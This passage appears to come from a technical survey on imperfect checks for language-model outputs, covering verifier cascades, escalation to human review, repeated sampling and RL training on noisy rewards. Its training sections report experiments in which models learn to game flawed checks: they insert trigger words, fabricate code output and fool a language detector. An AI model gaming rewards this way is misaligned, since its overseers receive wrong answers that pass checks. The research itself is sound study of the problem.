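Running the cheap checks first means fewer outputs reach the expensive ones. Suppose that compiling a program costs 0.01, running its tests costs 0.1, asking a judge costs 1 and human review costs 100. Of the 1,000 programs in the running example, the compiler rejects 150, all of them wrong. Of the rest, 355 pass the tests, and the judge then passes 90% of the right programs and 30% of the wrong ones.

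| Check | Programs checked | Cost | Right programs left | Wrong programs left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Compiler | 1,000 | 10 | 300 | 550 | 35% |
| Tests | 850 | 85 | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| Judge | 355 | 355 | 256.5 | 21 | 92% |

About 278 programs remain, and the three checks have cost 450 in total. If the judge had run before the tests, it alone would have cost 850. Compiling first saves much less, because it costs 10 and avoids 150 test runs that would have cost 15.

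Human review of a random tenth of the remaining programs costs about 2,780, six times as much as all the earlier checks combined. On average, the reviewers find only two of the 21 wrong programs, at about 1,300 each. Random review is therefore an expensive way to remove mistakes, but the reviewers' labels are valuable for measuring how often the automatic checks go wrong.

The judge also discards 28.5 correct programs while removing 49 wrong ones. If replacing each correct program costs 10, that adds 285 to the judge's cost of 355, for a total of 640. The judge is worth using only if each wrong program it removes would have caused harm costing more than 13.

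### When checks miss the same mistakes

The judge's 30% false-accept rate in this example applies to the 70 wrong programs that passed the tests. Measuring the judge on all 700 wrong programs could give the same figure and still be badly misleading. Suppose it accepts 210 of the 700, which is 30%, but 42 of those 210 are among the 70 that passed the tests. Its false-accept rate on the wrong programs that reach it is then 60%.

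With this judge, 256.5 right programs and 42 wrong ones remain, so precision is 86% instead of 92%. The judge now discards about as many right programs as wrong ones (28.5 and 28), and the harm from each wrong program must reach about 23 before the judge is worth using.

Different checks are likely to miss the same mistake when it is subtle. A program that handles ordinary inputs correctly but fails on a rare one can pass the tests and look right to a judge. Each check's error rates should therefore be measured on outputs that passed all the earlier checks. Multiplying error rates measured separately assumes that the checks' mistakes are independent.

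Rao and Callison-Burch examined the cases where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human labels. The language models gave the same verdict as Jev in 96.0% of these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these disagreements with the human labels may not be mistakes. On most of the rating scales, Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the rubric did not state. If so, combining judges still wouldn't bring the ratings closer to what people meant.

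### Sending uncertain cases to a dearer check

Most of the money spent on random review goes to checking correct programs. An escalation rule instead sends a case to a more expensive check only when confidence in the cheaper check's result is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops such a rule for judges that choose the better of two answers.

One method measures a judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. The method then compares the judge's verdicts with human labels to look for a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people often enough. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it for as long as the labels support the required level of agreement, with a margin for chance.

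Suppose the target is 90% agreement with people, with a 10% risk of setting the threshold too low. A threshold that accepts 100 labelled verdicts qualifies if five of them disagree with people, because a judge that disagreed 10% of the time would produce five or fewer disagreements only about 6% of the time. Six disagreements would be too many, because the same judge would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time.

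The cheapest judge evaluates each case first. If its confidence is below the threshold, the case goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide. Jung and colleagues tested several rules on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Cases judged automatically | Runs that met the target |
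|---|---|---|
| Accept GPT-4-turbo's verdict if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use the lowest threshold for GPT-4-turbo that met the target on the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Use three judges in sequence, with a margin for chance | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The margin reduced coverage only slightly but nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target. On a set of chatbot conversations, the rule reached over 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of cases, and models cheaper than GPT-4 decided 88.1% of the judged cases. These judges are old, but the calculation works with any judge. It guarantees agreement with most people, not correctness, and only for new cases that resemble the labelled ones.

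*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second mode of evaluation, which the system tries on uncertain cases before it abstains from an automatic verdict. With both modes, the system accepted more verdicts than it could with one, and the observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, use two score thresholds to decide whether an agent completed its task. The system rejects attempts with low scores, accepts those with high scores and leaves the rest to a person. They found that the usual margin for chance is too small when many attempts share the same tasks. On one set of web tasks, using that margin let the system decide 98% of attempts automatically. The chance that more than a fifth of those decisions would be wrong was supposed to be at most 5%, but it was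 17.5% when Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks.

Their own method sets the thresholds by resampling tasks. When at most 10% of automatic decisions were allowed to be wrong, a small judge they trained could handle 30% of the work on tool-use tasks and 59% on another set of web tasks. These figures are for automatic rejection, so people still had to read the attempts that looked successful. On a large set of code repairs, neither this judge nor the frontier models helped much, because the outcome depended on hidden tests that the judges could not see.

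An error limit of this kind restricts the share of rejections that are mistaken, not the share of good work that is lost. In the set where 98% of attempts could be decided automatically, only about 16 in every 100 attempts had succeeded. A rule that rejects 98 of those 100 must discard at least 14 of the successes, yet as few as 14% of its rejections would be wrong, well within the 20% limit.

Escalating from one LLM judge to another mainly saves money. Rao and Callison-Burch found that starting with Jev and passing uncertain cases to a fast language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they used the human labels to choose the thresholds. Passing those cases to more expensive models helped even less. A different kind of check, such as a new test or a human reviewer, is more likely to catch what the judge missed.

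Escalation also can't help when a judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge sorts the 355 programs that passed the tests into three groups:

| Judge's verdict | Right programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Confident pass | 200 | 6 |
| Unsure | 75 | 34 |
| Confident reject | 10 | 30 |

Reviewing the 109 unsure cases costs 10,900, compared with 35,500 for all 355. If the reviewers make no mistakes, 275 correct programs and 6 wrong ones remain, so precision is 98%. Finding each wrong program this way costs about 320, a quarter of what it costs under random review.

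Now suppose that 18 of the 34 wrong programs in the unsure group are persuasive enough to get a confident pass. The review cost falls to 9,100, which makes the rule look more efficient, but 24 wrong programs remain and precision drops to 92%. Reviewers can detect the problem by also checking a random sample of the confident passes. A sample of 50 would contain about five wrong programs, compared with one or two before.

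## Picking the best of many attempts with an imperfect check

In repeated sampling, a model produces N outputs for the same task and the system submits one that the check accepts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes a common version, in which the software around a model keeps generating outputs until one passes. More attempts make it more likely that at least one output is right, but also that a wrong one passes the check.

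### The success formula

Let a be the chance that one attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. In the earlier notation, a = πT and s = πT + (1 − π)F. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the check rejects all N with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. An accepted attempt is right with probability a/s, whether the system takes the first one or picks at random. Multiplying the two gives

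success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

If nothing passes, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. As N grows, the success rate levels off at a/s, the precision of the check. The table applies the formula to the check from the earlier examples, which passes 95% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | 30% of attempts right: at least one right | Submits a right one | Submits a wrong one | 5% of attempts right: at least one right | Submits a right one | Submits a wrong one |
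|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28.5% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 71% | 18% | 23% | 18% | 36% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% | 19% | 40% | 26% | 52% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 20% | 100% | 33% | 67% |

On the harder task, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 5% to 26%, but they also raise the chance of submitting a wrong program from 10% to 52%. With a single attempt, the system usually submits nothing. Halving the false-accept rate would raise the maximum chance of success on this task from one third to one half, whereas extra attempts cannot raise that maximum.

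False rejects do less damage than false accepts because the system can try again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* treats them as reducing throughput, not precision, but this is only a rough approximation when the check also makes false accepts. If false rejects lowered the true-accept rate from 95% to 50%, the ceiling on the easier task would drop from 80% to 68%. A proof checker given the right theorem makes no false accepts, so the ceiling is 100% and false rejects only add time.

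### Why a weak model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the argument about the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They asked whether a weak model with many attempts could match a strong model with one. They generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, using the benchmarks' original tests as the check and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the reference.

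With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy equals the share of correct programs among those that pass the tests. For several weaker models, this share was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could match it. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

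Some of the apparent false accepts may be correct programs that the larger test sets wrongly reject, as Zhang's audit of MBPP+ suggests. Stroebl and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the smaller test set, from every model, failed the larger one. The models they tested are old, but the ceiling applies to any model whose check accepts some wrong programs.

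Programs that passed the tests but were wrong also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did. Resampling until the tests pass therefore doesn't make up for a weak model's poorer style.

### When another attempt does more harm than good

The formula assumes every task is equally hard. In practice, a rejection is evidence that the task is hard, so an answer that passes after several rejections is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first attempt.

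Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with estimates for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time on 58% of the tasks, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. If the model retries each task until a program passes, the accepted program is correct 84% of the time when it comes on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

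If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt is already not worth making, even if it costs nothing to run. If the harm is twice as large, only the first attempt is worth making, and if it is more than about five times as large, none is. In the paper's experiments with real samples, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted.

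Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took before an answer passed, and had human experts regrade the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of answers that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Some of the rejected answers may be what the paper calls lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning leads to a correct final answer. Two LLM judges also rejected more of the answers that took more attempts, but in every group they rejected far fewer than the experts did.

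### Attempts that fail together

Using an average success rate in the formula makes repeated sampling look better than it is. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 27% correct per attempt on MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

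With thousands of attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reaches 98%. The accuracy of a majority vote, which submits the model's most common answer, stays near 43% because a wrong answer is more common than the right one on more than half of the problems.

Averaging the formula over tasks of different difficulty solves this part of the problem. The averaged formula still assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, but a model may write nearly the same program repeatedly. If ten attempts at the easier task in the table amounted to five copies each of two programs, the chance of success would be 47% instead of 79%. Iyengar's method doesn't model such duplicates, so it may overestimate the chance of success with large numbers of attempts.

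Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each succeed less than 5% of the time on 38 of the 128 MATH problems. If their failures were independent, mixing the two would raise success by about 5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 1.6 points.

### Planning with a small labelled pilot

Iyengar's paper introduces SPLIT, a planner for dividing a fixed budget between models, attempts and checking. The user first runs a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task, and records which attempts are right and which the check accepts. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often models fail together, and how often the check is wrong. It then uses the formula to predict the success rate of each option the budget allows, and chooses the one with the highest prediction.

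Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks in each dataset and tested the resulting plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each plan fell short of the best option in hindsight.

| What had to be decided | SPLIT | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models and attempts on MATH, with a simulated check | 0.5 | 12.4 (always use the strongest model) |
| Models and attempts on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, with real tests | 0.6 | 0.9 (always use the strongest model) |
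| Number of judge verdicts per answer on GPQA | 0.02 | 2.6 (always ask for one) |
| Score needed to accept a patch on SWE-bench Verified | 0.3 | 2.6 (always 0.5 out of 1) |

The gap on MATH is large because the fixed rule submitted nothing at the smallest budgets, where the strongest model was too expensive. A person would be unlikely to follow the rule in that case. The difference on CodeContests could be chance. SPLIT's figures in the last two rows come from the best of several versions. A version that used one average error rate for all SWE-bench tasks fell short by 2.4 points, barely better than the fixed rule.

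In the SWE-bench results, the right strictness depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check discarded good patches and the agent had no second try. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The share of issues solved doesn't penalize wrong patches, so a user who would rather have no patch than a bad one might still want the check.

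SPLIT is better at choosing between options than at predicting exact success rates, because an error that affects all options equally doesn't change their order. Iyengar compared SPLIT with a power law, a simple curve fitted to the pilot's results, by using both to make forecasts for many more attempts than the pilot contained. With a simulated check, SPLIT's forecasts were off by 1.9 points on average and the curve's by 7.6. With real tests on code, SPLIT's advantage shrank to about half a point.

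The simple curve forecast coverage more accurately on MATH and CodeContests, with an error of 2.6 points against 3.3. It was also more accurate when the system submitted the top-scoring patch on SWE-bench, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3. When all models cost the same per token, the fixed rule of always using the strongest one beat SPLIT by half a point on CodeContests.

A pilot is also useful only if it resembles later use. When Iyengar's pilots contained a few of the oldest systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

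### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Replacing the model changes the check's error rates as well as the base rate. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's mistakes are more often on rare inputs, which the tests leave out.

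Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but they measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, and found the opposite trend, with a higher share for weaker models. The two findings can both hold because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one 90%, and all right programs pass. If each writes 1,000 programs, about 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs pass along with its 100 right ones, so 12% of its passes are wrong. About 31 of the strong model's 100 wrong programs pass along with its 900 right ones, so only 3% of its passes are wrong.

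LLM judges show a similar pattern. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15 without an answer key. As the model that wrote the answers got stronger, the judges caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. Filtering answers with a judge can therefore help a weaker model catch up with a moderately stronger one. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%.

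When a check gives scores, its tendency to accept more of a larger model's wrong answers may come largely from the threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on answers to MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers than of Llama 3.1 8B's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce.

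This suggests that the reward models generally scored the larger model's answers higher, both right and wrong, so a higher threshold corrects for it. The comparison covers only two models from one family, and it shows how many reward models changed direction, not how much they changed. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a stronger model may require better tests.

Old error rates can therefore mislead even when the check has not changed. Suppose a new model raises the share of correct programs in the running example from 30% to 60%, while the false-accept rate rises unnoticed from 10% to 30%. The old rates would imply that 93% of the passing programs are correct, but only 83% are. With those rates, Rogan and Gladen's correction would also estimate the new model's success rate at 69% instead of 60%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* therefore recommends measuring false accepts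 on the model's own mistakes, not on planted mistakes or another model's.

### Submitting the top-scoring attempt

A system can also submit the highest-scoring attempt instead of any attempt above a threshold. With many attempts, its success rate then depends on how often attempts with the highest scores are right. In the earlier table of judge scores, 75% of outputs that scored 9 or 10 were right, as were 80% of those that scored 10. If every task had that pattern, the success rate would level off at 75% for a system that accepts any 9 or 10, and at 80% for one that submits the highest-scoring attempt.

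Taking the top score does worse if the judge gives some wrong outputs especially high scores. If only 60% of the outputs scoring 10 were right, and accuracy at every other score stayed the same, top-score selection would level off at 60% accuracy, while accepting any 9 or 10 would reach about 65%. With more attempts, the system would be more likely to produce one of these high-scoring wrong outputs.

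In Iyengar's results, choosing the top-scoring attempt helped on two benchmarks and hurt on a third. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several judges and reward models was right on 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for accepting any answer that the judges passed. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, while accepting an answer on a single judge's verdict reached 46% to 49%. On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 attempts, choosing the top-scoring patch beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points.

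*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that accepting any output that scores above a threshold does better than taking the top score for the same amount of computation, and that both methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation. Iyengar's fixed thresholds generally approach a different limit from top-score selection, so the two methods can converge only if the threshold becomes stricter as the budget grows. *ROC-n-reroll* also proves that results with few attempts generally can't be used to predict how either method will do with many. A team that plans to generate 100 attempts per task should therefore test its selection rule with 100, since a rule that works well with four may stop improving soon afterwards.

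## Training a model on an imperfect check

Using a check to pick the best of many attempts doesn't change the model, but training the model with the check's verdicts as rewards does, so a check that accepts a mistake can make that mistake more common in what the model writes later.

### From a verdict to an update

Many trainers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or one of its variants. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

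1. The model writes several attempts at the same task.
2. The check gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

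The table shows what one wrong verdict does in a group of eight attempts.

| Right attempts | Mistake by the check | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | None | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 of 8 | Passes one wrong attempt | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 8 | Fails one right attempt | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 8 | None | – | 0 |
| 0 of 8 | Passes one wrong attempt | +2.65 | −0.38 |
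| 8 of 8 | Fails one right attempt | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A mistake has the largest effect when it produces the only pass or the only fail in the group. If all eight attempts are wrong and the check fails them all, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. But if the check passes one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice what a right attempt gets in the first row. False accepts are therefore especially harmful on hard tasks, where the group may contain no right attempts.

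On a hard task, a false reject usually means the model misses a chance to learn. If the check rejects the only right attempt out of eight, all eight rewards are 0 and there is no update. On an easy task, a single false reject pushes the model strongly away from a right answer, but the other seven attempts still push it towards right answers.

### Correcting for random errors

Cai and colleagues model the check as a source of random noise. Every right output has the same chance T of passing and every wrong output the same chance F, whatever else the output contains. If the true reward is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, then

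average observed reward = J × true reward + F.

With the check from the running example, a right program earns 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95 on average and a wrong one earns 0.10.

The backward correction solves this equation for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − F) / J.

A pass then gives a reward of (1 − 0.10)/0.85 = 1.06, and a fail gives (0 − 0.10)/0.85 = −0.12. Neither is a possible true reward, but they average out correctly. A right program passes 95% of the time, so its average reward is 0.95 × 1.06 − 0.05 × 0.12, or about 1. A wrong program passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.10 × 1.06 − 0.90 × 0.12, or about 0. This is Rogan and Gladen's formula applied to a single verdict, and it has the same weakness. If a judge accepts 60% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, a pass gives a reward of 5 and a fail gives −5, so chance strongly affects each update.

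The forward correction avoids dividing by J and needs only the false-reject rate, 1 − T. It multiplies each attempt's update by 1 − T if the attempt passed and by −T if it failed, or 0.05 and −0.95 in the example. The average weight is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0 for a right program and 0.10 × 0.05 − 0.90 × 0.95 = −0.85 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong programs less likely on average, and right ones more likely because probabilities must add up to 1.

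Cai and colleagues estimate the false-reject rate during training by rechecking a sample of rejected answers. A rule-based checker grades every answer, and a small language model called TinyV re-examines a random 10% of those rejected. If 60 answers pass and TinyV overturns two of the rejections it re-examines, that suggests about 20 false rejects in total, or a rate of 20/(20 + 60) = 25%. The estimate assumes that nearly every answer the rules accept is right and that TinyV's verdicts are reliable.

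### Why normalising can cancel a correction

GRPO's third step undoes the backward correction. If four of eight attempts pass, the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 become advantages of +1 and −1. Corrected rewards of 1.06 and −0.12 average 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so they also become +1 and −1. Subtracting the average removes any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any common multiplier. Cai and colleagues therefore use a fixed or slowly changing scale in place of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they don't subtract the group average either.

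On four small models, appeals combined with the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over uncorrected rewards from the rule-based checker. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing the false-reject rate. The forward weights are the ordinary rewards minus T, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this for the idealised case, but argue that the constant matters in practice because groups are small and the algorithm limits the size of its steps. Accuracy also hardly changed when they deliberately gave the method false-reject rates that were too high or too low.

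Dropping the normalisation may account for some of the improvement. When all eight attempts fail, ordinary GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

### The J threshold

If the errors are random, the noise model implies that even uncorrected rewards push the model in the right direction on average, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues turn this into a theory of how training develops. A right attempt earns T on average and a wrong one F, so after normalisation their advantages differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the chance that an attempt is wrong and η is the learning rate, then

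rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong attempts die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. If J is 0, nothing changes on average.

Above the threshold, noise affects how long training takes but not its final result, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". When 30% of attempts are right, the advantage gap is 2.18 for a perfect check, 1.78 for the check in the running example, and 0.20 for the judge that accepts 60% of right attempts and 50% of wrong ones. Training with that judge would initially be about eleven times slower than with a perfect check.

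False rejects also slow down the last part of training. With a perfect check, a rare wrong attempt late in training gets a large negative advantage. Random false rejects add more failures, which makes that negative advantage smaller. According to the theory, reducing errors tenfold at this stage takes about three times as long with a perfect check, but ten times as long with random false rejects.

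The theory also requires the model to produce a right answer occasionally, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks and corrupting the rewards at random. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, training made a model less accurate even though J was positive. They made the check accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Rad and colleagues' theory doesn't predict this drop. Real training uses small groups and a limited number of steps, so noise may do damage that the theory's averages don't capture.

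### When the model can learn to trigger the error

The theory allows T and F to change during training, but then the current J no longer predicts where training will end. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checking errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add errors to the check and still measure true accuracy. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% of questions correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2%, at the sampling setting used in training.

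| Errors added to the check | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
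| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors slowed training, but accuracy was still fairly high. When the check rejected half of its right answers, though, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. Systematic false rejects did little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme version, the check rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

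The false accepts had much worse effects. When the trigger word was "Certainly", models began their answers with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then mostly did the sum properly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them passed, so the attempts in a group had equal rewards and training stalled. "Certainly" was the less harmful of the two trigger words, but the models still scored 21 and 39 points lower than when trained with a perfect check.

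When rewarded for including the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code. They could not run it, so they made up its output. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The models could have earned the same reward by inserting the word into an otherwise normal solution, but training reinforced the whole style of answer in which the word usually appeared. That style rarely led to a correct sum, so accuracy collapsed.

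J did not predict this collapse. The trigger only added false accepts, so every right answer still passed. T therefore stayed at 1, and J, here equal to 1 − F, could fall to 0 but no lower. Rad and colleagues' theory assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here those with the trigger always passed and the rest always failed.

### Which triggers do the most damage

To find out what separates the two words, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's "conditional advantage". They calculated every output's advantage with the perfect check, then averaged over the outputs that contained the trigger. A positive result means that such outputs are right more often than others. They then trained OLMo separately with each of dozens of three-word phrases as the trigger. Here are four examples:

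| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with right answers spread during training, even if they were uncommon at first, and accuracy then levelled off. A common phrase associated with wrong answers could destroy the model's ability to do the task. When the phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, OLMo ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear, because right answers without them also earned rewards.

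A low initial false-accept rate still does not guarantee safety. Egashira and colleagues report a complete collapse even though the initial rate was very low. They also compared a check that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided check falsely accepted fewer answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

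How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" got wrong answers accepted only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally, presumably because right answers were now more likely to be accepted.

The starting model makes a difference as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole had no effect on it.

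Using the perfect check on one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, even though the models kept writing the trigger, because the perfect check still rewarded right answers over wrong ones. The researchers had to use it on every other step to prevent the "python" collapse.

These triggers are artificial, and the task is simple arithmetic. OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to the smallest models. The idea of a trigger is realistic, since some LLM judges have accepted wrong answers because the answers began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

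### Training on real but weak tests

Zhang's experiment, from July 2026, used errors that nobody had planted. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded by MBPP's tests, about three per task, and the other by MBPP+'s, about 105 per task. Zhang repeated this five times with different random seeds. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main question and the criteria for answering it before seeing the results, and later repeated the procedure with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

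The Qwen model trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other copy. On 292 tasks that neither copy had trained on, scored with the larger test sets, it did 0.20 points worse. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, so the extra reward was mostly measurement error.

Some of the 8.37 points probably come from mistakes in MBPP+, since Zhang's audit found confirmed errors in only about 48% of the Qwen programs that passed MBPP and failed MBPP+. The figures were 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, whose programs Zhang audited less thoroughly. The audits, unlike the comparison on new tasks, were exploratory.

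The difference of 0.20 points is small, but training with either set of tests improved the models by only about two points on new tasks. The result rules out a large loss in this setting, but a loss of 0.74 points, at the edge of the interval, would still be more than a third of that improvement.

Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests. Programs that failed MBPP+ made up about 15% of rewarded attempts both early and late in training. The share did not grow in later runs of 800 steps either, though the test on Llama would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. The untrained models already made most of the same recurring mistakes, and on the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another.

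The models were small, the tasks were short, and training lasted only 800 steps. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer programs. Zhang is the paper's sole author and discloses that language models ran the analyses and drafted the text, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Predicting where false accepts will fall

Before training, each model wrote 16 programs per task. Zhang used these to calculate each task's "leakiness", the share of programs passing MBPP that fail MBPP+. If 12 of the 16 programs pass MBPP and three of those 12 fail MBPP+, the leakiness is 25%.

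This audit predicted well which tasks' weak tests would reward suspect programs. Across 216 tasks, a task's leakiness before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewarded programs that failed MBPP+ during training. Differences in difficulty between tasks did not explain this correlation. On the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed MBPP+, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama.

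The prediction is about where two test suites disagree, so some of the flagged tasks may have faulty MBPP+ tests. It also doesn't predict where training will do harm. Qwen improved less on new tasks with leaky tests when it had trained on the weak rewards, but the opposite was true for DeepSeek.

Even so, the audit can save a lot of work. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the suspect passes. Filtering out the worst tasks, as the Qwen Team did, would have a similar effect but lose some training data. A sample of 16 programs is small, though, and training revealed false accepts on 74 tasks where the audit had found none.

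### Random, persistent and learnable errors

The findings of these studies conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different kinds of error. Suppose three checks each pass 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, so each has a J of 0.85. The first gives every wrong program a one-in-ten chance of passing. The second always passes the same tenth of wrong programs, because its tests miss their particular mistakes. The third passes any program that contains a certain comment, which a tenth of the wrong programs happen to have.

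With the first check, the errors largely average out over many attempts. Rad and colleagues' theory and Cai and colleagues' corrections describe this situation.

With the second, some wrong programs pass every time, so on those tasks they earn the same reward as correct ones. In Rad and colleagues' theory, training gradually concentrates on whichever successful solution was most common at the start. That could be a wrong program, since one that always passes would count as successful. But a mistake that passes one task's tests usually doesn't help on the next task, which may be why Zhang saw so little damage.

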